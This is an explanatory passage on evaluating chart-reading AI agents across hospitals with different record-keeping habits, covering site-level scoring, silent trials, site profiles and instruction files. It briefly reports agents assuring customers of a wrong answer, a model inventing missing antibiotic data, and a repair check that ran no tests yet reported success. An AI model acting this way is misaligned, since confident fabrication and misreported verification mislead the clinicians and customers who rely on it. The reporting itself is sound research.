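| A new examination | Test patients for the condition, for example with a supervised dose of penicillin | It costs a lot, and some tests carry risks |
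| Later outcomes | Wait to see whether a suspected illness appears | It takes time, treatment can change the outcome, and somebody has to record it |

Whatever source they use, evaluators have to check some patients who have no entry. If they send only patients with a penicillin label for allergy testing, they will find false labels but no missing ones. The source can contain errors, as patients' memories do, as long as these are unrelated to the errors in the chart and so don't favour an agent that copies it.

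### Reporting each site separately

Given a sound key, the simplest design is to test the agent at several sites and publish a score for each. Suppose an agent is right in 90% of cases at site A and 70% at site B, and four-fifths of the test cases come from A. Its overall score is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%

Staff at B who read only the overall score would expect less than half as many errors as they will get.

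Evaluators first choose sites whose recording practices differ, then draw a random sample of cases at each. To estimate an accuracy of p to within d either way, with 95% confidence, they need about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

cases. For an accuracy of 80% and a margin of five percentage points, n is 246 per site. With samples of this size, two sites' scores have to differ by about seven points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

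Some questions need many more charts. Suppose the evaluators want to know what share of patients with a condition the agent finds. If they expect it to find about 80%, they need 246 patients who have the condition. If one patient in ten has it, a random sample must include about 2,460 patients.

The evaluators should also prepare the answer key in the same way at every site, because a worse key at one site could make its scores differ from the others. The study of care-home residents, *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, tested one language model across several health systems. The sites used different versions of the model, though the team doubts that this mattered much. To save money, the team had a single research assistant review each note from Johns Hopkins, which probably led to more human errors in the key there.

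Another possible reason is case mix. Evaluators can partly allow for it by scoring simple and complicated cases separately:

| Site | Right in simple cases | Right in complicated cases | Share of cases that are simple | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| B | 85% | 55% | 50% | 70% |

If B had A's mix of cases, the agent would score 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 55% = 79% at B. Case mix therefore explains nine points of the 20-point gap. The other 11 may come from recording practice or from other differences between the sites, such as how well the agent's search tool works with the local software. This correction requires knowing which cases are actually complicated. If evaluators judge that from the charts, a site whose staff write little will appear to have simple cases.

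### How much of the variation lies between sites?

A list of scores for 50 sites is hard to interpret, and evaluators may want to know how much the site matters overall. Statisticians measure this by splitting the variation in results into a part between sites and a part within them. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) does this for AI agents that write software. It measures how software repositories handle agents' contributions, not record-keeping, but the same method would work for agents that read records.

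A programmer or agent who wants to change a project's code submits a pull request, and a person or an automated rule eventually merges it into the project or closes it. Russo measured how long this took. In Russo's example, one repository resolves three requests after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and another takes 20, 40 and 80 hours. The longest wait in each repository is four times the shortest, but a typical wait in the second is 20 times as long as in the first. Most of the variation is therefore between the repositories.

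The model for the real data, leaving out adjustments for things like the size of the change, is

log(1 + hours) = overall average + u + e

where u is how far the repository's typical wait is from the average and e is how far the individual request is from what is typical there. If τ² is the variance of u and σ² the variance of e, the share of variation between repositories is

ICC = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

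ICC stands for intraclass correlation. In the small example it is about 0.9.

Russo estimated an ICC of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.52) from 25,841 agents' pull requests in 392 public repositories, after adjusting for the request, the agent and the repository's visible features. About two-fifths of the remaining variation in waiting times therefore lay between repositories. Russo then compared agents with people in 280 repositories that had enough requests from both, using a simpler set of adjustments:

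| | Agents' requests | People's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between repositories | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| Variance within repositories | 2.53 | 3.00 |
| ICC | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents as for people (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.18). When waits last several hours, requests in a repository one standard deviation slower than average wait about 2.8 times as long as usual if they come from agents and about 2.2 times as long if they come from people.

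The reason is unclear. Repositories might have unwritten rules about agents, or developers might run agents in projects where they can approve the results themselves. Pull request size also varied more between repositories for agents than for people, so part of the difference may exist before anyone reviews the code. Removing one unusual repository lowers the main estimate from 0.39 to 0.31.

For an agent that reads charts, the outcome would be whether it answered correctly, and the groups would be hospitals. Even a small ICC would matter. For N cases with m from each hospital, the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise estimate of average performance across hospitals is

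N / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

These are the results for 1,000 cases if the ICC is only 0.05:

| Where the cases come from | Equivalent number of independent cases |
|---|---|
| One hospital | 20 |
| Ten hospitals, 100 cases each | 168 |
| A hundred hospitals, ten cases each | 690 |

A developer who wants to know how well an agent will perform across hospitals would therefore learn as much from 20 cases at 20 hospitals as from 1,000 cases in Boston.

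The ICC alone doesn't show why sites differ, and it can mix the effect of the site with the effect of the product. Of the 392 repositories in Russo's study, 285 had received requests from only one of the five agents, so comparing the agents' average results would partly compare the repositories they worked in. If each hospital buys one chart assistant, a ranking of the assistants will also partly compare the hospitals.

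### The same cases, written up in several ways

To isolate recording practice, evaluators can hold the cases constant and change only the records:

1. They choose cases whose facts they know, such as recorded consultations or fictional patients.
2. They study how staff at each site write, including what they leave out, copy, abbreviate or keep in another system.
3. They produce a version of every case for each site. Staff from the sites can write up the same recording, or software can apply the habits found in step 2.
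4. They give the agent every version, with the same question and the same answer key.
5. They compare the results case by case.

Suppose evaluators write up 200 cases in the style of site A's records and again in the style of site B's. The agent gets both versions right in 138 cases and both wrong in 18. It gets only the A version right in 42 cases and only the B version right in two. It therefore scores 180 out of 200 (90%) on A's records and 140 (70%) on B's.

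All 20 points of the gap now come from the records, because the patients are identical. The margin of error is about 5.9 points. With separate samples of 200 patients at each site, the margin would be 7.6 points, and the evaluators would need about 333 patients per site to match the paired design. They can also read the 42 cases that the agent got right only in A's version and find out which missing or misplaced entry caused each error.

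Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, made a closely related comparison. They used MIMIC-IV records of 1,053 emergency admissions and gave language models four versions of each. The models had to choose the patient's diagnosis from 50 groups. These are the average scores of four models with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters:

| What the model read | Correct |
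|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% |
| Emergency triage record and earlier medical history | 25.4% |
| Summary of the kind that benchmarks use | 39.7% |
| History from the discharge summary | 45.3% |

Moving from the triage record to the benchmark-style summary raised the average score by 14.2 points, while the best and worst of the four models never differed by more than 4.4 points on the same version. Writing style explains little of the 14.2-point gain. Having a model rewrite the triage version as a narrative raised scores by only 1.5 points. Deleting the names of diagnoses from every version left the gap about the same.

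Hindsight is a likely reason, because someone who writes up a case at discharge knows what was wrong with the patient and can pick out the symptoms that turned out to matter. But MIMIC-IV has no doctor's note from the time of arrival, so the triage version also lacks things patients had already told the doctor. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight.

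The answer key is the main diagnosis code for the stay, which usually rests on the doctors' notes, so agreeing with the doctor would raise a model's score even if the doctor was wrong. The experiment also compares records from different moments at one hospital, and the gap between two hospitals' records could be larger or smaller. It does show that scores for the same patients can change a great deal depending on the records used.

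Fictional cases suit this design. The company generator behind Era by Eon already fixes the facts before selecting which applications will record them. Synthetic Hospital could similarly write up each patient according to several hospitals' habits. Park and colleagues have shown that part of this is feasible. For their realism test, they converted the charts of five MIMIC-IV patients to Synthetic Hospital's layout, using fixed rules that spelled out abbreviations and rearranged sections but left the doctors' sentences unchanged. They conclude that software can convert one hospital's records to another's structure while preserving the clinical content. But a new layout can't restore what staff never wrote, so a test would also have to vary what the records leave out.

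Simulated cases can include only the record-keeping habits that evaluators have found. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that such cases can represent missing information and the conventions of a specialty, but that claims about how an agent works in an institution need a study that follows the agent in that institution.

### Silent trials

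One way to measure the effect is a silent trial. The agent runs on a hospital's live records, but staff don't see its answers and it can't change anything. The evaluators decide in advance which cases and questions to include. They save each answer with a copy of everything the agent's tools returned. Later they establish the facts from an outside source and grade the saved answers against them.

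This design includes local habits that nobody has thought to describe, and it tests the agent on the record as it stood at the time. A silent trial would quickly expose the delay in the police force that took more than a week to record most crimes. The saved copies matter because, without them, an agent rerun a month later will read notes that staff wrote after they knew the answer.

The copies also help explain errors. If the fact needed for the answer was in the material the tools returned, the model misinterpreted it or didn't use it. If the fact was elsewhere in the hospital's systems, the search failed. If it wasn't recorded anywhere, the agent could at best have reported that it had no answer.

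In a silent trial, the agent can't ask anyone a question, so the trial underrates an agent that would ask about a doubtful entry. The trial also doesn't show how staff would use the answers. The evaluators need a rule for when to alert staff, for example if the agent notices that a patient is about to get a drug that could kill them.

Trials on live records seem to be uncommon in AI research on emergency department overcrowding. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* covered 32 studies, and only one tested its system prospectively in real time. Twenty-seven relied on internal validation, which means testing on data from the same source as the training data, and 25 did not examine whether the system would work in other settings or conditions.

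Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel describe a pilot of an assistant in a European university hospital's own live system. Over a month, 28 physicians in nine specialties used it in 482 conversations, and 64% of the physicians used it daily. But the physicians could see the assistant's answers, and frequent use doesn't show that those answers were right.

It is also uncertain how well a short local trial predicts what happens later. Russo hypothesizes that an agent's first weeks in a repository might predict later problems, such as abandoned or reversed changes, better than its benchmark score does, but nobody has tested this yet.

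### Repeating the test

A local result can go out of date because recording practice can change within a year, as it did at Greater Manchester Police. An institution therefore has to repeat its test regularly, and also after events likely to change the records, such as a new template, payment rule or software update.

Repeat tests can be smaller than the first one if they only need to detect a large drop. Suppose a hospital has established that its agent is right 90% of the time. Staff could then check 60 new cases every three months and investigate if the agent got 12 or more wrong.

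| True accuracy now | Chance that the check triggers an investigation |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 70% | 97% |

The check would almost certainly detect a fall to 70%, but it would miss a fall to 80% nearly half the time. Combining the results of several quarters would make slow declines easier to detect.

The hospital should draw the 60 cases at random, because staff who check only the answers someone complained about will mostly find obvious mistakes. Staff should also save some old cases with their records and rerun the agent on them. If its score falls on new cases but not on the old ones, the records or the patients have changed. If it falls on both, the cause is more likely an update to the model or its tools.

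### Who tests locally, and who can afford to?

Many hospitals already do some local testing. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, such as programs that estimate a patient's risk of getting worse. Of these hospitals, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked them for bias. So about 40% of all hospitals both used such models and had checked their accuracy locally.

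The survey was done before most hospitals had agents that read charts, and it doesn't show how good the checks were. A hospital that compared a model's predictions with its own diagnosis codes would count as having tested the model, even if the codes missed half the cases. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in a health system were more likely to test. An independent hospital may keep its records quite differently from the places where developers test their products, and it is also less likely to find out how this affects the products' performance.

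The European Union's AI Act will require some attention to local conditions for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Under Article 10, the data that providers use to train, validate and test such a system must take account of features particular to the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as the system's purpose requires. Recording practice is arguably part of that setting, although the article doesn't mention it.

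Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A council whose caseworkers keep half of what they know in private notebooks might struggle to show this. But neither article requires anyone to measure a system's accuracy separately at each site.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including decisions about benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

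The main obstacle for small sites is the number of cases needed. If it takes 20 minutes to establish the facts of a case and grade the agent's answer, 246 cases take 82 hours, and a quarterly check of 60 cases takes 20 hours. A large hospital can spare that time, but a rural clinic that sees five suitable patients a month would need about four years to collect 246 cases, and its recording practice might well change in the meantime.

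A clinic can still learn something from a small test. If an agent makes no serious mistake in 30 randomly chosen cases, the clinic can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 10%. A 10% rate is too high for advice on allergies but may be acceptable for a draft letter that a doctor will read carefully.

Clinics can also pool their results, using the same split of variation that Russo used. Suppose an agent averages 85% across a network of clinics, and the clinics' true accuracies have a standard deviation of five points. One clinic tests 30 cases, and the agent gets 21 right (70%). Chance alone could easily move a score based on 30 cases by several points, so the best estimate for this clinic lies between its own score and the network's average. The usual formula gives the clinic's own score a weight of

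0.05² / (0.05² + 0.85 × 0.15 / 30) = 0.37

and the estimate is 85% − 0.37 × 15 points, or about 79%.

The calculation assumes that the clinic is typical of the network. If its staff keep records in an unusual way, 70% may be close to the truth and the pooled estimate will be too optimistic. Someone should read the nine cases the agent got wrong before relying on the pooled estimate. If most of them involve the same missing entry, the low score probably isn't due to chance.

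## How can an agent be designed to allow for local record-keeping?

Suppose the clinic that tested 30 cases reads the nine its agent got wrong and finds that seven of the errors have the same cause. The agent looked for allergies in the allergy field, but staff had put the older ones in free-text memos. A more capable model might have thought to check the memos, but a receptionist could have explained in one sentence that staff used them this way.

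### A site profile for one clinic

A site profile is a written description of a site's recording practice that the agent reads before it opens any records. This one is for an invented family practice, Elm Road:

| Topic | What the agent needs to know | How the clinic knows | Check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where allergies are | In the allergy field since June 2014. Before that, in memos, which nobody has transferred. | Practice nurse, plus 40 charts read in September 2026 | September 2027, or when the software changes |
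| A blank allergy field | For patients who joined since June 2014, reception asked and the patient reported none. For earlier patients, it means nothing. | Reception phoned 30 newer patients with a blank. 28 had no allergy. | March 2027 |
| Out-of-date list | The "hospital medicines" list stopped updating in March 2025. Use discharge letters for anything later. | Software supplier | When the supplier repairs the link |
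| Standard wording | "Chest clear" is already in the template for coughs, so it is weak evidence. | Template file | When anyone edits the template |
| Whom to ask | The duty nurse, if the answer affects a prescription today. Otherwise, add the question to Friday's list. | Practice manager | When the rota changes |

Each row gives information that the agent can't easily work out and that would change what it does. The row on blanks roughly describes P_s(R|W). If it also gave the share of true allergies that staff record, the agent could calculate how strongly a blank suggests that a patient has no allergy.

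The people who make the entries should supply the content, because a manager may know only the official procedure. Somebody then has to check their account against a random sample of charts and, for the meaning of blanks, with the patients. Elm Road's 28 out of 30 has a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 98%, so the agent shouldn't treat a blank as proof. Once a row passes its check date, the agent should treat the matter as unknown until someone renews the row.

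In *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026), Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues at the software company SAP propose a similar store for companies. They have tried it only in a proof of concept about purchasing. Each entry holds one rule, with its source, the situations it applies to, the required action and the reason for it. A department owns each rule and approves changes to it. If a company lowers the invoice discrepancy it will accept from €250 to €100, someone changes one entry and every agent follows the new limit.

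Including the reason helps the agent handle cases that nobody foresaw. An agent that knows why Elm Road distrusts the hospital list can still use the list for a prescription from 2023. Programmers often leave reasons out of the rules they write for agents. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study in which 74% of such rules gave no reason.

### Does it help to describe a site to a model?

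The closest evidence comes from related tasks, such as removing identifying details from medical notes before researchers use them. American privacy rules list 18 categories to remove, such as names and dates, but hospitals also have their own identifiers. At Texas Children's Hospital in Houston, these include the abbreviation "TCH", the names of buildings and staff pager numbers.

Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, tested eight language models on 100 cancer notes from that hospital. With a prompt that covered only the 18 official categories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 211 identifiers, 61 of them local. After the researchers added four categories of local identifier to the prompt, with examples, it missed 13 local identifiers. The model also started to delete medical content, so the share of its deletions that were correct fell from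 88.1% to 80.7%. Adding examples of what to keep raised that share to 82.9%.

The team wrote the additions after studying the model's mistakes on these same notes, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. Another model, MiniMax M2.5, found fewer identifiers with the local categories than without them. Still, 14 more elaborate designs, in which models checked or voted on each other's work, did no better overall than a single prompt. Adding a second model doesn't help much if both models lack the information needed to interpret "TCH".

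Some of the deletions that looked wrong were correct, because the hospital's trained annotators had overlooked many local abbreviations when they prepared the answer key. An expert reviewed 49 of the disputed deletions and found that all were genuine identifiers. The team then corrected the key for the ten notes where it disagreed most with the models. On those notes, the original prompt caught 97.2% of identifiers according to the old key but only 84.7% according to the corrected one. The prompt with local categories caught 98.0% according to the corrected key. The difference between the prompts is exaggerated here because the team chose the notes with the most disagreement. Still, the results suggest that insiders can stop noticing their own conventions, which is a reason to have an outsider help with a site profile.

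A profile also needs limits on what it may change. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HEM-Med*, give an example of how to set them, though their system recommends drugs for intensive care patients and does not deal with record-keeping. It learns from 149 American hospitals. For a finding a, such as a diagnosis, and a drug m, it calculates the share of patients with a who received m, both across all hospitals and at hospital h. The local habit is the difference:

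Δ_h(a, m) = p_h(m | a) − p(m | a)

The system stores general experience separately from strong local differences. It counts a difference as strong only if the difference is at least 12 percentage points and the hospital has enough cases. A further step penalises drug combinations that may interact badly, regardless of the hospital's habits.

Removing either part made the results worse. Without the separation of general from local experience, the F-score for matching what doctors had prescribed fell from 0.453 to 0.422. Without the interaction step, the share of recommended drug pairs with a potential interaction rose from 8.3% to 12.5%. But the findings come from the records, so if a hospital records a diagnosis only in its sickest patients, the system will mistake that recording practice for an unusual prescribing habit.

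An agent that reads charts could use the same division. It would use general medical knowledge to judge how strongly a childhood rash suggests an allergy, and the site profile to find where staff recorded the rash. A fixed safety rule, such as never declaring a drug safe for someone with a recorded severe reaction, should override both.

Profiles also have to keep working when circumstances change. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026), from the companies ObserveAI and New Measure, simulates this for customer support. A "builder" model reads an invented company's documents and chats and creates a support agent. The company then changes its rules five times, and the builder has to update the agent each time. One of the invented companies, an airline, starts with more than 10,000 documents.

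Some of the airline's agents searched the original documents, while others used condensed notes that the builder rewrote after each change. Agents using the original documents solved 11 to 13 percentage points fewer tickets when a rule had changed than when it was new. With condensed notes, the drop was only 3 to 7 points, because rewriting removed the old rule. Agents with condensed notes also cost less than half as much to run per ticket, and the savings covered the cost of rewriting after about 80 tickets.

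Outdated versions of rules did the most harm when the agent held many of them. When the agent held every rule it needed, it solved about seven in ten tickets, but only about one in three if it also held six or more outdated versions. A clinic should therefore archive old rows of its profile somewhere the agent doesn't look, except for those that explain old records, such as the row on memos. A good profile is not enough on its own, since about four in ten airline tickets failed even when the agent had all the right rules.

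### What programmers' instruction files show

Programmers already write something like site profiles. More than 60,000 public code repositories contain an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent reads at the start of each session. The file may explain how to run the tests or where a type of code belongs. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) examined 557 real sessions and found that 35.4% of agents' interactions with documentation involved instruction files and 25.1% involved agents' working notes. Reference manuals for programming interfaces, which human programmers rely on, accounted for 1.3%.

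It is less clear whether documentation makes agents more successful. The most encouraging result is from Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026). *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development* tested an agent called SWE-Agent on 57 software problems, with or without passages from documentation that other AI tools had written about the code. The agent solved 25 problems (43.86%) without documentation and 27 to 30 (47.37% to 52.63%) with it, depending on which tool wrote the documentation. That is a relative gain of 8% to 20%, but two to five extra successes could easily be due to chance.

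Larger tests of instruction files found little or no benefit. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose programmers had written such files. The programmers' files raised the average success rate by 2.4%, which could be due to chance, and increased costs by up to 19%. Files written by AI lowered success slightly and raised costs by 20% to 23%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no measurable effect in 288 runs with two agents and calculated that any effect was smaller than about 10 to 15 percentage points. The agents failed mostly because they wrote the wrong code, and knowing more about the repository would not have prevented that.

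In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, the agents did take the files into account. They used a tool called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. But general descriptions of a repository did not help the agents reach the relevant code sooner, presumably because they could find it by searching.

The results may differ because Wang and colleagues gave the agent passages chosen for each problem, while the other two studies used one standing file for every task. Also, an agent working in a code repository can read the code and run tests to check its work, but an agent in a clinic can't discover by searching that Elm Road's receptionists stopped asking a question. A site profile might therefore help more than a typical instruction file, but nobody has shown this on patient charts. Enda and colleagues report that the document agent at Hokkaido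 University Hospital that could search files and run code also had an orientation text and seven sets of instructions for particular subjects. Its high score therefore doesn't show what the orientation text contributed.

Gloaguen and colleagues advise including only what is unusual about a repository and isn't already written elsewhere. The same rule would keep a clinic's profile short enough for someone to maintain.

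### "No", "not asked" and "not found"

A profile explains what a blank usually means at a site. Software can go further and distinguish individual blanks, if staff have a way to enter the difference and the agent's tool passes it on:

| What the tool returns | What happened | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No | Staff asked, and the patient reported no allergy | An allergy is unlikely |
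| Not asked | Staff marked that they had not asked | Nothing either way |
| Not found | The tool searched the field, and it was blank | Whatever the site profile supports |
| Search failed | The tool could not reach the system, or hit a limit | Nothing, so try again or report the failure |

Many tools return the same empty list in all four cases. A model may then fill in the missing information, as GPT-4.1 did with antibiotic data at Keio University Hospital. A clear "search failed" message would give the model something true to report, though it would not guarantee a better answer.

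Each entry should also include provenance metadata that records who wrote it and when, when the event happened, and whether the author typed the words, copied them or used a template. Hospitals already hold some of this metadata, and TRACE used Epic's to find copied text. An agent can use it to recognise when three identical sentences record a single observation.

Labels work best together with a profile. In the experiment on coronary patients, writing "Not measured" made almost no difference until the prompt also explained why doctors skip tests. Labels also take staff time, and a receptionist in a hurry may click "No" to close the form, which is worse than leaving the entry blank.

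### Would standard records make profiles unnecessary?

Shared standards already include some of these distinctions. FHIR, the exchange standard that ChatEHR uses, has codes that mark an empty list as "nil known", "not asked" or "unavailable", and a standard way to attach provenance. OMOP (Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership) is a common set of tables and codes into which hospitals convert their records for research. With either standard, a developer can write one query for diabetes and run it at many hospitals, instead of learning the layout of each database.

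That saves a lot of work, although agents still make mistakes with standard data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026), the best system answered 77% of questions about FHIR records correctly.

But a format fixes how software stores an entry, not whether anyone makes it:

P(in the standard database | fact) = P(staff record it | fact) × P(conversion keeps it | staff record it)

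A good standard brings the second factor close to 1. If staff record 95% of cases of a condition at one site and 50% at another, the sites' standard databases will contain at most 95% and 50% of cases. FHIR's code for "not asked" likewise appears only if a person or program enters it.

Converting two hospitals' records to the same tables can even hide differences in what their blanks mean. OMOP gives each patient an observation period, during which a missing entry is supposed to mean that the event didn't happen. Researchers need some such assumption to count cases, but it would have been wrong for most of the patients without a recorded vaccination at the regional health provider described earlier.

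Institutions could instead standardise the practice itself. The police in England and Wales have come a long way towards this under national rules, but it took about a decade of repeated inspections, and forces still differ in how much of the reported crime they record. It would also be a mistake to remove every difference, since a cancer ward and a family doctor need different notes. The sensible combination is a shared format with a local profile. (FHIR has "profiles" too, but these are technical rules about which fields a system must support.)

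### Asking the staff

Some facts aren't recorded in any system, so the agent has to ask someone. Hospitals already have documentation specialists who look for gaps in doctors' notes, often because of billing, and send the doctors written questions. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026), Cohen, Shah and colleagues, all at Amazon, tried to automate this work.

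They began with an audit of 3,000 primary-care visits in the United States. A model drafted a note from each visit's transcript, and the team compared it with the note in the EHR. Another model then classified the reason for each missing fact:

| Why the draft lacked the fact | Share | Who or what could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| It was only in the EHR, such as a dose | 32.9% | A search of the EHR |
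| The doctor saw or felt it but didn't say it aloud | 32.0% | The doctor |
| It was in the transcript, but the model left it out | 14.9% | A better draft |
| The speakers only implied it | 11.2% | The doctor |
| The doctor used everyday words for something specific | 2.6% | The doctor |
| The speech software misheard it | 0.8% | The doctor |
| Other | 5.6% | Unclear |

A doctor could therefore supply about 47% of what was missing. No person checked the model's classification, so these shares are approximate.

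The automated routine has three steps, which the team calls draft, ask, update. The model drafts a note, asks one question of up to 20 words about the most important gap, and adds the answer, which can be up to five words long. It repeats the last two steps until it has used up its questions or has nothing useful to ask.

The routine made notes from real visits only slightly more complete. They contained 46.9% of the expected facts before the questions and 48.8% after up to five. If doctors could supply 47% of the missing facts, asking about all of them would have added about 25 percentage points, but the routine added about two. This is likely because a typical draft lacked many facts and a five-word answer supplies one or two. Billing codes improved more, from an F-score of 31.4 to 44.3 out of 100, because a single answer can settle a code. This suggests that an agent should ask questions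 when a decision depends on one fact, rather than to make a record generally complete.

Even these gains are probably overestimated, because another model played the doctor and could see the reference note or the descriptions of the correct codes. A real doctor may misremember or not reply. The team also did not measure how much of doctors' time the questions would take.

About 9% of the 21,309 questions made the result worse. In 39% of these cases, the question was about something already settled in the draft or transcript. In 40%, the answer added nothing, but the model rewrote the draft anyway and introduced mistakes. Developers can prevent much of this by having the model leave the draft unchanged when an answer adds nothing.

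An agent also needs a rule for when a question is worth the interruption. Let p be the chance that a patient has a condition that makes a drug harmful, L the harm if they get the drug, and c the cost of asking a nurse. If the nurse can find out reliably, the agent should ask when

p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L

Suppose staff judge a fairly mild harm to be as bad as 30 interruptions. The agent should then ask when p, the chance of the condition, is above 1 in 30, or 3.3%. At the two invented sites, where a blank left a 0.6% and a 5.3% chance, it should ask only at the second. Without a profile, it would have to ask at both or at neither. For a reaction that could kill, the threshold c / L is tiny, so it should ask at both.

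Questions add up quickly. At the second site, 950 of 1,000 patients have no entry. If one in 20 of them needs the drug, the nurse gets about 48 questions and finds two or three patients with the condition. Several agents with similar instructions could also each ask the same question. If staff get too many questions, they may start to answer without looking, as people do with too many alerts. A clinic can limit the number by giving agents a shared daily allowance, with an exception for emergencies, and by storing each answer where all of them will find it.

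### Searching a second source, or giving no answer

An agent can often avoid asking a question by searching elsewhere first. In the Amazon audit, a third of the missing facts were already in the EHR. The agent may have to interpret what it finds. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (2026) describes a test in which models compare 105 clinical notes with 14 tables of hospital data. Confirming that a patient had anaemia, for example, requires knowing which haemoglobin levels count as low.

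In the earlier example of the two agents, prescriptions revealed 30 of the 50 patients whose condition staff had not recorded. Of the 920 patients with no sign of the condition in either the diagnosis list or the prescriptions, 20 (2.2%) have it. That is below the 3.3% threshold, so the agent can run a second search instead of asking the question. This calculation assumes that the second source has information of its own. If the pharmacy's list were a copy of the diagnosis list, the agent would learn nothing more by checking it.

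When two sources conflict, the profile can help if it records how reliable each one is at that site. In the earlier example of two prices, the more accurate system was right in 83% of disagreements. If an agent referred every disagreement to staff instead of using that system's price, they would review about six cases for every error prevented. This is worthwhile for a large contract, but probably not for a reminder email.

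If the agent declines to choose between two conflicting values, it should report both values, their dates and authors, the places it searched, and who could settle the matter, so that the reader doesn't have to start again.

Agents have trouble declining to act when the records they need are missing. In one part of Context2Agent Bench, Devanathan and colleagues deleted important clauses from the company's documents and left the support tickets unchanged. This lowered the typical builder's success rate by 15 percentage points. One deleted clause named the team that handled exports of audit logs. Without it, the agent should have left the team field alone or passed the ticket to a person. Agents from six of the seven builders failed every such ticket. They sent the requests to a team that appeared only in a retired note and assured the customer that this was right.

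By contrast, outdated pages that contradicted the current ones did no harm as long as they were visibly marked as drafts or archived. The agents needed a current rule to prefer over the old one. A profile should therefore include rows for what nobody knows, such as "We have not checked how weekend staff record falls. Ask before relying on a blank."

### One patient through the whole design

The patient who got a rash from amoxicillin at age six is now 46 and has been registered at Elm Road since 1998. They have a chest infection, and a doctor asks the agent whether penicillin is safe.

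1. The agent reads the profile. This patient joined before June 2014, so a blank allergy field would mean nothing.
2. Its tool searches the field and returns "not found". The agent treats the allergy as unknown and turns to the memos.
3. A memo from 2003 reads "?pen allergy, rash as child". The metadata show that a doctor typed it 17 years after the event.
4. The agent looks for other evidence. A hospital letter from 2019 lists a penicillin allergy but describes no reaction, so it may only repeat the clinic's memo. The prescription list shows a course of co-amoxiclav, which contains amoxicillin, in 2011.
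5. The sources now conflict. If the patient took the tablets without trouble, a serious allergy is unlikely. But a prescription doesn't prove that anyone took them, and the answer affects today's treatment, so the agent sends the duty nurse one question: "Did the patient finish the 2011 co-amoxiclav, and was there any reaction?"
6. The patient remembers finishing it with no reaction. The agent reports this along with the memo and the letter, and the doctor makes the decision.
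7. The nurse enters the rash, the 2011 course and today's date in the allergy field, so nobody has to repeat the search.

If the patient doesn't remember, the agent should not say that penicillin is safe. The doctor can then choose another antibiotic or refer the patient for an allergy test.

Without the profile, the agent might have read the blank field at step 2 as "no allergy". It might also have counted the memo and the letter as independent evidence of the allergy if it had no metadata. The design added one question and one entry to the staff's work for this patient, besides keeping the profile.

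A mistake in the profile could mislead the agent. In the same case, if the profile had wrongly recorded that staff had moved all the old memos into the allergy field, the agent would have had a written reason to trust the blank field.

### Profiles that go out of date

Outdated instruction files can mislead coding agents. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took outdated instructions from three real repositories and had agents fix bugs with the instruction left as it was, corrected or removed. One outdated line gave the old location of some tests, and agents followed it in 78 of 80 runs. In 19 of the 40 runs by Claude Sonnet 5.5, its first check of the repair ran no tests, but the computer reported success because of how the agent had issued the command. The agents still fixed nearly every bug, so their success rate would not have revealed the problem.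 No agent corrected the instruction file in any of the experiment's 732 runs.

Coding agents usually recover from such a mistake because the missing folder produces an error or an odd result. An outdated clinic profile could do more harm, because a wrong statement about what a blank means would produce no error.

Wrong guidance can also be worse than none. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026), Mehtiyev and colleagues tested agents with a file of written standards that sometimes asked for a worse practice than the existing code used. Agents chose the better practice in every scored decision when the standard asked for it, in 33% when there was no standard, and in none when the standard asked for the worse practice.

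An agent may notice that its instruction file conflicts with the code and still follow the file. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file and the code used different conventions. Agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Xu and Wu attribute this to the file reaching the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output, which models learn to rank lower as protection against malicious text.

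The remedy was a one-sentence instruction in the user's settings to follow the existing code where it disagreed with the documentation and to report the disagreement. Agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices. The documentation was outdated in every project, so the experiment doesn't show how agents would behave with this instruction when a team has just adopted a new standard and the code doesn't follow it yet.

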